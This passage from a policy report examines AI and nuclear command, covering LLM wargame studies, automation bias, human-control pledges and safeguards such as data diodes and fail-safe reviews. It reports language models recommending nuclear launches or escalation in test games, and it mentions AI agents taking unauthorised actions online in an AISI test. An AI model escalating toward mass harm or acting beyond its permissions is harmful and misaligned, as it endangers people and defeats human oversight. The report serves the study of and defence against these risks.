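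All-out nuclear war occurred three times, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. It had already escalated so far that a single error was enough to cause all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

### One model in different tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether nine language models would recommend a nuclear launch. Each model advised a country that had armed its nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. Launching would win immediately, with no retaliation. The prompt presented this as an academic game, with no mention of civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of three situations and four languages. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended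 launching every time, even when its country was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 90 percent of runs when its country was losing, and never in the other two situations.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic questions and no score. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

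Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of the escalation answers were nuclear. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as in Payne's and Touchent's, so its results can be compared:

| Test | What escalation could gain | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory | Reached the tactical-strike level in 1 of 6 games |
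| Payne, with a deadline | Territory, with the final balance deciding the winner | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Certain victory without retaliation | Launched in 90 of 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | No score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of escalation answers |

The same model could therefore look reckless or restrained depending on the task. A rate from one of these tests is weak evidence of how a military tool built on the model would behave, because the tool's designers would choose the instructions, options and goal.

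The list of options alone can also produce a result. In the arms-control scenarios, a model could only cooperate or decline, and GLM and Gemini declined about 70 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated some questions with an extra choice that let models propose something else. The models used it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Many of the original refusals may therefore have occurred because the models had no option to cooperate conditionally.

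It is unclear whether newer models are more or less dangerous than those of 2023. The safety-trained models in Rivera's game rarely used nuclear weapons, while the newer ones in Payne's often did, but the two games rewarded different things. To find out, researchers would have to run successive generations of models through the same game. Jensen and colleagues also had no experts answer their scenarios, so nobody knows whether human advisers would recommend nuclear threats less often than the models, which did so in 8 to 23 percent of answers. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive.

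### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This share ranged from 13 percent for Gemini to 42 percent for DeepSeek.

If a language model's recommendation changes because of chance or the order of the options, while the facts of the crisis stay the same, that is a form of computational error, even if each answer sounds sensible. Sometimes two courses of action are equally defensible, and neither answer is wrong. But a user who asks once will see only one of them and may take it for the model's considered judgement.

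Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10 percent of its answers to a question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, while one who asks five times has a 41 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that a model gives only 1 percent of the time.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found similar instability when models could write freely, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five models to advise an American president on a crisis over Taiwan, then scored how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives about 0.08, and the researchers treated 0.25 or more as a sign of different content. One pair of GPT-4's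 answers to the same prompt scored 0.73. The first answer advised against sending more troops for the time being and recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and permitting crews to use non-lethal force.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model answer the same prompt almost identically each time, but rewording the prompt can still change the answer. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning and ran them at temperature zero. The advice varied more than paraphrases of a single answer would, but less than it had at the default temperature of 1. For most of the models, it varied about as much as at 0.2. Users can't remove this variation by changing a setting, because different staff officers will phrase the same question differently.

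Some changes of wording had much larger effects. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when its country was already winning, and in no Japanese runs. With the English prompt, telling it to reason only in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often wrote about moral cost and the deaths of millions, although the prompt mentioned neither. Most of the models that launched nearly every time in English also did so in Japanese, so changing the language does not reliably prevent launches across models.

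The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models in Jensen's study recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 percent of escalation answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may be sensible, unlike one caused by reordering a list, because states have different nuclear policies. The models sometimes referred to these policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But an analyst who used such a model to imagine an opponent's thinking might get a stereotype from the training data and have no easy way to tell.

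Repeating a question tests only whether a model answers consistently, so it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Teams with a vulnerable command system

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used wargames to test how people behave when NC3 is open to attack. The 580 players, in 115 teams, acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state. Schneider told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister, so that the discussion resembles a national security council. Each team received two pages of intelligence, one on whether its own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack and the other on whether it had an exploit, a way to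 break into the opponent's system.

The designers wanted to compare three theories. Uncertainty about the technology might lead players to strike first, or it might make them cautious. Confidence in it might lead to aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* found little support for the first theory, since fear of a cyber vulnerability gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that had an exploit, because they became overconfident in it and planned more aggressive campaigns against the opponent's nuclear forces. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a secret advantage makes its owner bolder.

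Some vulnerable teams wanted to delegate launch authority in advance to lower commanders, or to experiment with automation, so that they could still retaliate after an attack on their command system. Both steps make a force harder to disable but easier to use by mistake, which weakens the "never" half of the always/never standard. The measures a government takes to protect itself after its network is hacked could therefore contribute to an accidental launch months after the crisis.

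The teams were much more restrained than the models in Payne's tournament:

| | Teams | Put nuclear forces on alert | Used the cyber exploit | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 115 | 33% | 16% | 0 |
| Second scenario | 97 | 81% | More than 60% | 9% |

Nine uses in 97 games are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 17 percent. The comparison with the models is only suggestive, because the rules did not give the human teams territory for escalating.

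Teams with a nuclear expert were not noticeably more restrained than teams without one. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first scenario, older teams put their forces on alert more often. Of the 23 teams with an average age of at least 50, 11 did so, compared with two of the 13 with an average age under 30.

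The handouts made the situation clearer than it would be in reality. The game's designers told a team that it had a working exploit, whereas a government would have to rely on untested code from its own hackers. Real leaders might therefore be less overconfident than the players, or more overconfident if the agency that built the exploit oversold it.

### People with machine advice

Governments that promise to keep a human in the loop assume that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly outside nuclear command.

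In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make officers trust AI more without teaching them enough to recognise its mistakes.

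The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake. It is also reasonable to switch to the machine's answer when the machine is usually right. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues avoided this second problem by making the advice worthless. Their participants looked at pictures, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

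People can also miss events because an automated aid fails to report them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the events. Those with a generally reliable aid responded to only 59 percent of the events that it failed to report, although they had the same instruments. In nuclear warning, the equivalent would be a filter that removed a real missile from an operator's list while the raw data still showed it.

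Nuclear command often uses a second person as a safeguard, but this may not help much with this kind of error. In a follow-up study in 2000, the same researchers and a colleague found that crews of two were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice or to miss what the aid had missed. Two people who each catch 60 percent of errors independently will together miss only 16 percent, but if they make the same mistakes because they rely on the same misleading screen, a common-cause failure, they will still miss 40 percent.

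Experience only partly protects people from following a computer's wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among the least experienced and about 45 percent among the most experienced. These radiologists were doing their normal task, without the pressure of a possible missile attack. Missile-warning officers have a further disadvantage, because radiologists regularly see real tumours and learn how their mistakes turned out, while no officer has ever seen a large nuclear attack.

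Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for an object missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. As software gets better, its errors become rarer, so the person checking it may catch a smaller share of them. The number of uncaught errors can still fall. If a machine's error rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and the share that people miss rises from 7 to 30 percent, uncaught errors fall from 7 to 3 in every 10,000 cases.

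People tend to rely more on an automated aid when they are short of time, as Stephen Rice and David Keller found in 2009 with people searching pictures for targets. This reliance improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, since they had no time to do better on their own. It is dangerous when a normally reliable system fails and nobody has time to find out. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

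Designers often propose that AI systems explain their recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. But in maze puzzles, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. For a missile warning, a statement such as "satellite shows a launch, radar shows nothing" would probably be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because an officer can check this by telephoning the radar station.

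In a flight simulator study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. In the crew study, training about automation bias led people to follow wrong advice less often, but did not make them better at noticing what the machine had missed.

The officers of June 1980 did better than most of these participants, but they could compare the display with data directly from the sensors. A human check is most likely to work when the person has a second source unaffected by the error and enough time to consult it. A person who sees only the machine's conclusion before approving it adds much less protection.

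Little public research examines whether officers make the same mistakes with AI advice as civilians do. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed senior officers at US war colleges and reported in 2023 that many supported using AI-enabled weapons and tools that they did not trust. Their distrust might make them check the output more carefully, but a survey of attitudes can't show how an officer would respond to a confident recommendation with only four minutes to decide.

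### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also appeal to a government because it removes the human check. A threat to start a nuclear war against an opponent that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer will launch automatically once the opponent crosses a line, the leader can no longer back down, and the threat becomes easier to believe.

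*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with members of the British Parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they come to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that governments will be tempted to build such systems for coercion. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, was built for retaliation and left the final decision to people.

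Including serving politicians makes this study more informative than a survey of the public alone. But respondents read that the system existed and would work as described, whereas in a real crisis Britain would have only Russia's claim that it did. Counting missiles would not show whether software will launch them or whether someone has kept a hidden off switch. The two-choice scenario also leaves out the possibility that an opponent responds to the announcement by attacking the system's sensors or communications.

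The threat is credible because no leader can cancel it, but this also makes it dangerous, because no officer can stop it after a false alarm. If the computer mistook a rescue flight for NATO intervention, or if an intruder altered its data, nobody could step in to doubt it as Petrov did.

### Players, models and duty officers

Few of the people in these experiments resemble those who would handle a real warning. The wargame players included business and technology executives from around the world, according to the Hoover Institution, where Schneider works. They are a reasonable stand-in for a cabinet, whose members may also know little about nuclear operations, but a poor one for a warning crew, which works from checklists it has rehearsed many times. Rehearsal could protect against panic, but at SAC in June 1980 the checklists kept an alert going after officers had stopped believing the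 display.

It is also hard to tell which way the artificial setting distorts behaviour. Players know that nobody will die, so they may take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. They also know that the designers have planned something, so they may be more suspicious of a warning than a duty officer would be on a quiet night shift.

The language models also differ from military tools in their setup and role. Researchers tested general-purpose versions with invented or simplified briefings, and in most tests the models made the decision themselves. A command would more likely give a model its own documents and instructions and use it to summarise reports or draft options. A biased summary could still do harm, perhaps more than a recommendation to launch, which any officer would question. None of these games measured how often a model leaves a crucial doubt out of a summary, or whether the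 reader notices.

The European Leadership Network wants governments and foundations to pay for more experimental wargames in which people and AI systems work together under pressure. The most useful version would put active-duty warning crews in their own simulators, insert false warnings without notice, and vary whether the software's assessment was right, wrong or missing. The armed forces already have the simulators and the crews, but they would probably classify the results.

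## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

The best-known safeguard against a nuclear war caused by software is a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have each made some version of this promise, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The paper does not list Israel or North Korea. The promise addresses the risk of a machine launching weapons without anyone's approval, but it does little about false displays, outdated records or intruders, which mislead people before they decide.

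### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | What must stay human |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Political control of its nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the President's decisions |
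| November 2025 | China | Control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the President's decisions, "in all cases" |
| 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgement, with oversight by the top leadership |

A government keeps a promise of human control over "the decision" as long as its leader gives the order, even if software prepared the briefing. The American, British and French promise also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, which presumably include at least some warning and intelligence work. Congress used narrower language in Section 1638, which protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions and so covers what happens after he has decided. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.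 The Trump administration returned to the wider wording in its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference.

Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. That may be an excuse to avoid limits, but the Arms Control Association also notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations.

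After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which might not cover a drone choosing a single target, as the broader wording would. Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The statement of November 2024 therefore remains more specific on nuclear use.

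A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

Outsiders have no way to check whether any state is keeping these promises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines anyway. If so, the promises rule out something few leaders want. But in the experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, an automated threat made people more willing to back down, which suggests one reason a leader might be tempted to hand over those decisions.

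### A human decision based on a machine's picture

Suppose a filter decides which satellite tracks reach the screen, another program combines them with radar and intelligence reports, and a language model drafts the summary that the President hears. He then chooses freely among his options, so his government has kept its promise of human control, which covers only the decision. But if the filter dropped a track or the summary left out a doubt, the people in the conference may not know to ask about it.

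In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the hardware and software that make it possible. Most of the promised safeguards concern authority, but AI is entering the hardware and software. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data.

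Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist, argued for more AI in nuclear command in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by CSIS, a Washington research institute. She said that responsibility always rests with the person who decides. But when the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible for a faulty AI contribution to that decision, she conceded that they could not.

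The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons, so it does not settle the question for filters that remove tracks before they reach an officer's screen. The definition requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, while a person "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. An officer working with such a filter can neither authorise the removal of a track nor step in to stop it.

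Several proposals would turn the promise into rules that can be checked. Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, called the US-China statement a "huge diplomatic win" and said the next step was internal guidance on where the forces may and may not use AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants Washington to define narrow roles for decision-support tools, with records that auditors can follow. It also wants "firebreaks" against function creep, so that a tool bought for a support task cannot take on a more sensitive one without new tests and approval. For example, software that diagnoses radar faults might later be used to decide whether to believe the radar's warnings. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* would require regular military reports on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

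A workable rule for "informing" might be that no attack warning goes to the President until a named officer has confirmed it with a sensor report that no model has filtered or summarised. Inspectors could check the logs for compliance. Confirmation might take a minute or two of the fewer than thirty available, which could be too long in a real attack from a nearby submarine. The Association also favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would relieve the time pressure. Barrett and colleagues' fault-tree model supports this in principle, since its estimated risk fell when forces spent half the time at lower alert.

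### Separate paths and simpler backups

The best evidence that independent data paths work comes from June 1980, when direct lines from the sensors showed that NORAD's data were false. Such lines protect against a fault or an intruder in one processing centre, but they protect much less if both paths run the same software.

Even separately written programs can share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated anti-missile system, all from one specification. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions,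 two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model, even from another company, may therefore repeat the first one's mistake, which makes it a weaker check than a telephone call to a radar station.

Showing operators the raw sensor data guards against software that hides or mislabels an event, provided they have time to look. The Space Force's satellite filter would remove roughly 5,200 tracks a month if it performed as it did in its trial. A crew could recheck a random 1 percent of these, about 52 a month, and over many months this might reveal a faulty filter. But if the filter wrongly removed one real missile, the sample would have only a 1 percent chance of including it. Showing the rejected tracks in a fainter colour would let an officer overrule the software at any moment, but it would bring back some of the clutter the filter was meant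 to remove.

A tested, simpler backup helps when operators no longer trust the main system. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. This was possible because the manual controls still worked and staff knew how to use them. A nuclear command post would have only minutes, so its crews would need to practise switching to the backup often. The backup also needs different software from the main system. Even then, an attacker might want to force a switch if the backup is easier to deceive.

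Engineers can also limit which systems a model can write to. A data diode is a link with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can physically travel in just one direction. A nuclear command could use one to give a model a copy of the warning data while leaving it no electronic route back to the sensors or the launch network. American nuclear power plants use such devices to protect their control systems. The AI agents that took unauthorised action on the internet in AISI's test show why a physical barrier is stronger than an instruction to stay within limits. But a diode cannot stop a person from acting on a model's wrong answer, and technicians still need some way to bring in updates.

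### Testing for an event that has never happened

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A general certificate of quality would therefore be weak evidence that a warning tool is reliable. FAS recommends testing each nuclear use separately for false alarms, deliberate deception and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and testing the human crew and the software together. An earlier FAS memo proposes giving DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office a role on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves trade-offs in the modernisation of the arsenal.

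A cautious way to test new software is to run it beside the old system for years without letting crews act on its output. The satellites detect about 65 real launches a year, judging by the Space Force's published figures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1 percent of launches, engineers would need about 300 in a row without a miss, which would take more than four and a half years. They would have to start the count again after a major update to the model. Even then, none of those launches would look like a large attack.

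Simulations can include attacks but cannot reproduce the confusion surrounding them. In an earlier Arms Control Association article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan writes that no current model can reproduce the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and argues for the precautionary principle.

To keep screeners alert to rare threats, airport security software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then immediately notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Supervisors learn how often each screener misses one, and screeners see more threats than they otherwise would. Warning crews might benefit from a similar method, but a simulated attack on live displays caused the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979. Commanders could run such simulations safely only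 on a separate copy of the system, where the crew would be more likely to suspect a test.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses across a country's nuclear forces, whereas a test examines one system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible, and NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct them.

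Some evidence suggests that these reviews find problems. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and the Navy later added coded locks to its submarine missiles. Bruce Blair's account of an electronic back door into a submarine radio network, if correct, also shows that investigators can discover faults that operators have missed for years.

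In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack-warning system. The government has not published the findings, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers looked at machine learning or whether anyone has fixed any problems they found.

NTI argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. It also notes that AI is entering intelligence analysis and targeting, which influence how leaders interpret a warning. To account for AI, reviewers would therefore have to start by listing every model whose output can reach a nuclear conference, including models that belong to other parts of the government. They could then ask who can change each model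 and what the crew would do without it.

In an essay for the Federation's roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests extending the screening of nuclear personnel as AI enters command systems, partly because some people's behaviour has changed after long interactions with AI. Periodic reviews of the AI itself are limited because a supplier may update a model many times between reviews.

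### Agreements between rivals

Communication between rivals can correct a misunderstanding that a country's own checks have missed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship, the Liberty. Without the message, Soviet officers might have mistaken the flight for an American intervention in the war.

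A crisis line is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on a more durable global network called CATALINK (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026).

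The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty is well suited to a hacked warning network. But the state whose system is affected judges whether the risk is serious enough to report, and by admitting to interference it would reveal to a possible attacker that the attacker's code was working. The agreement was in force during the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Moscow still protested about them.

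Launch notifications are meant to keep a rival from mistaking a real but harmless launch for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing this agreement despite suspending its participation in New START. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the one India launched by accident in 2022. Norway warned the Russian government about its 1995 research rocket, but the warning did not reach the radar crews.

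Sharing warning data would go further, because officers could ask the other side whether its sensors had detected the same thing. American and Russian officers monitored shared warning data in Colorado for several weeks around New Year 2000, when both governments feared the date change would crash their computers. They saw Russia fire short-range missiles in Chechnya. In 2000 the two presidents agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability. The Colorado experiment shows that sharing is technically possible in a calm period. In a crisis, a state might suspect that its rival had edited the feed, and a complete feed could reveal what the sender's sensors miss.

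Richard Danzig and others have suggested that the major powers discuss keeping out of one another's nuclear command networks. A pledge not to hack them would address intrusions that cause a false warning or make leaders fear a first strike. Governments would first have to say which networks the pledge covered, which is difficult because many carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them. A similar list of command networks could help hackers find their targets, whereas reactors are hard to hide anyway.

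Verification is harder still, because a government that finds no intruder can't tell whether its rival stayed out or hid well. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping the pledge, and that it would have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden intruder in a year. A year without a discovery would raise its confidence that the rival is complying only from 50 to 59 percent. Five such years would raise it to 86 percent if each year's search had an independent chance of success, but an intruder skilled enough to escape one search may escape them all. If investigators did find foreign code, they would still have to work out who planted it.

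Even an unverifiable pledge might do some good by leading governments to require senior approval before their agencies enter such a network. A state could also adopt that rule on its own. But an intelligence agency that stays out gives up a possible source of early warning, and a breach would look more alarming if the state responsible had promised not to attempt one.

The diplomatic setting is poor, as New START has expired and the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, nevertheless argues that there is more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions. In its view, rapid progress in AI is less of an obstacle than it seems, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Commercial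 testing standards are also partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. These standards could help states agree on good practice, but they would not let one state inspect another's software.

### AI as a safeguard

AI could also prevent some of the failures in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance, anomaly detection and the search for software flaws among the lower-risk uses. Anomaly detection compares what a system is doing with its normal behaviour. In June 1980, the command posts' screens showed different numbers of missiles, and software that compared them could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. A simple rule would be enough for that task, but machine learning might help with faults that nobody has described in advance.

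The best public evidence on diagnosing faulty sensors comes from spacecraft. In 2018 Kyle Hundman and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained a model to predict normal readings from a satellite and the Curiosity rover on Mars, then flagged readings that differed greatly from the predictions. The method found 80 percent of 105 known anomalies, and seven out of eight of its alarms were correct. Other researchers have since criticised the labels in this data set, so the figures may not carry over to other equipment. A warning crew could still use such a tool to learn early that a radar was failing. Letting the tool suppress the radar's warnings would be riskier, because an unusual reading might be the first sign of an unusual attack.

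Flaw-finding tools have produced strong results, including in DARPA's competition. Their mistakes are also easier to tolerate, because a missed flaw leaves the system no weaker than before and engineers can examine each report before changing anything. The main new dangers are that a repair is faulty or that someone steals the list of flaws.

At the CSIS debate, discussant Chris Andrews pointed out that human performance is a poor standard to defend. In 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear-armed missiles for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Andrews thought an automatic check might have helped, and Scharre agreed that such simple automation could be useful.

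### Whether to keep AI out of warning and advice

Mineiro would allow AI in almost every part of NC3 except the authority to release weapons. Her most persuasive reason is that faster analysis of a launch would leave the President more time to think. She added that missile-warning systems already use AI to process signals, so a ban would remove tools that crews rely on.

Scharre's best argument is that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train or test the software on. A system could therefore work well for years of peace, gain its users' trust and then fail in the crisis they bought it for. Engineers improved self-driving cars on the roads where they would later operate, and there were accidents along the way. Engineers can't practise with nuclear command software in a real nuclear war, and they can't risk the accidents. Scharre also doubts that an algorithm's forecast would give leaders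 more time if they then had to work out whether to believe it.

Mineiro and Scharre disagree less than the motion suggested. Mineiro said she had probably exaggerated her position for the debate, and she does not want generative AI to draft the response to an attack. Scharre accepts AI for designing chips and flying aircraft, where the task is the same in peace and war. He also said that truly explainable AI, whose workings people could inspect, would be an "absolute gamechanger". They mainly disagree about software that interprets warning data or advises on what the data mean.

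The lack of wartime data also counts against the older, rule-based programs, since nobody has tested them in a nuclear war. Engineers can at least read their code and work out afterwards why they failed, which is much harder with a neural network. The strength of the time argument depends on how the software saves time. If it adds an early assessment while the satellites and radars still report separately, a wrong answer causes some confusion, but officers can catch it. A command that drops the slower check because the software seems reliable gains more time but loses the means of discovering the error.

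Governments may act before this argument is settled. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that states could integrate AI more deeply despite the risks because they hope to gain a strategic advantage, and that others could follow for fear of falling behind.
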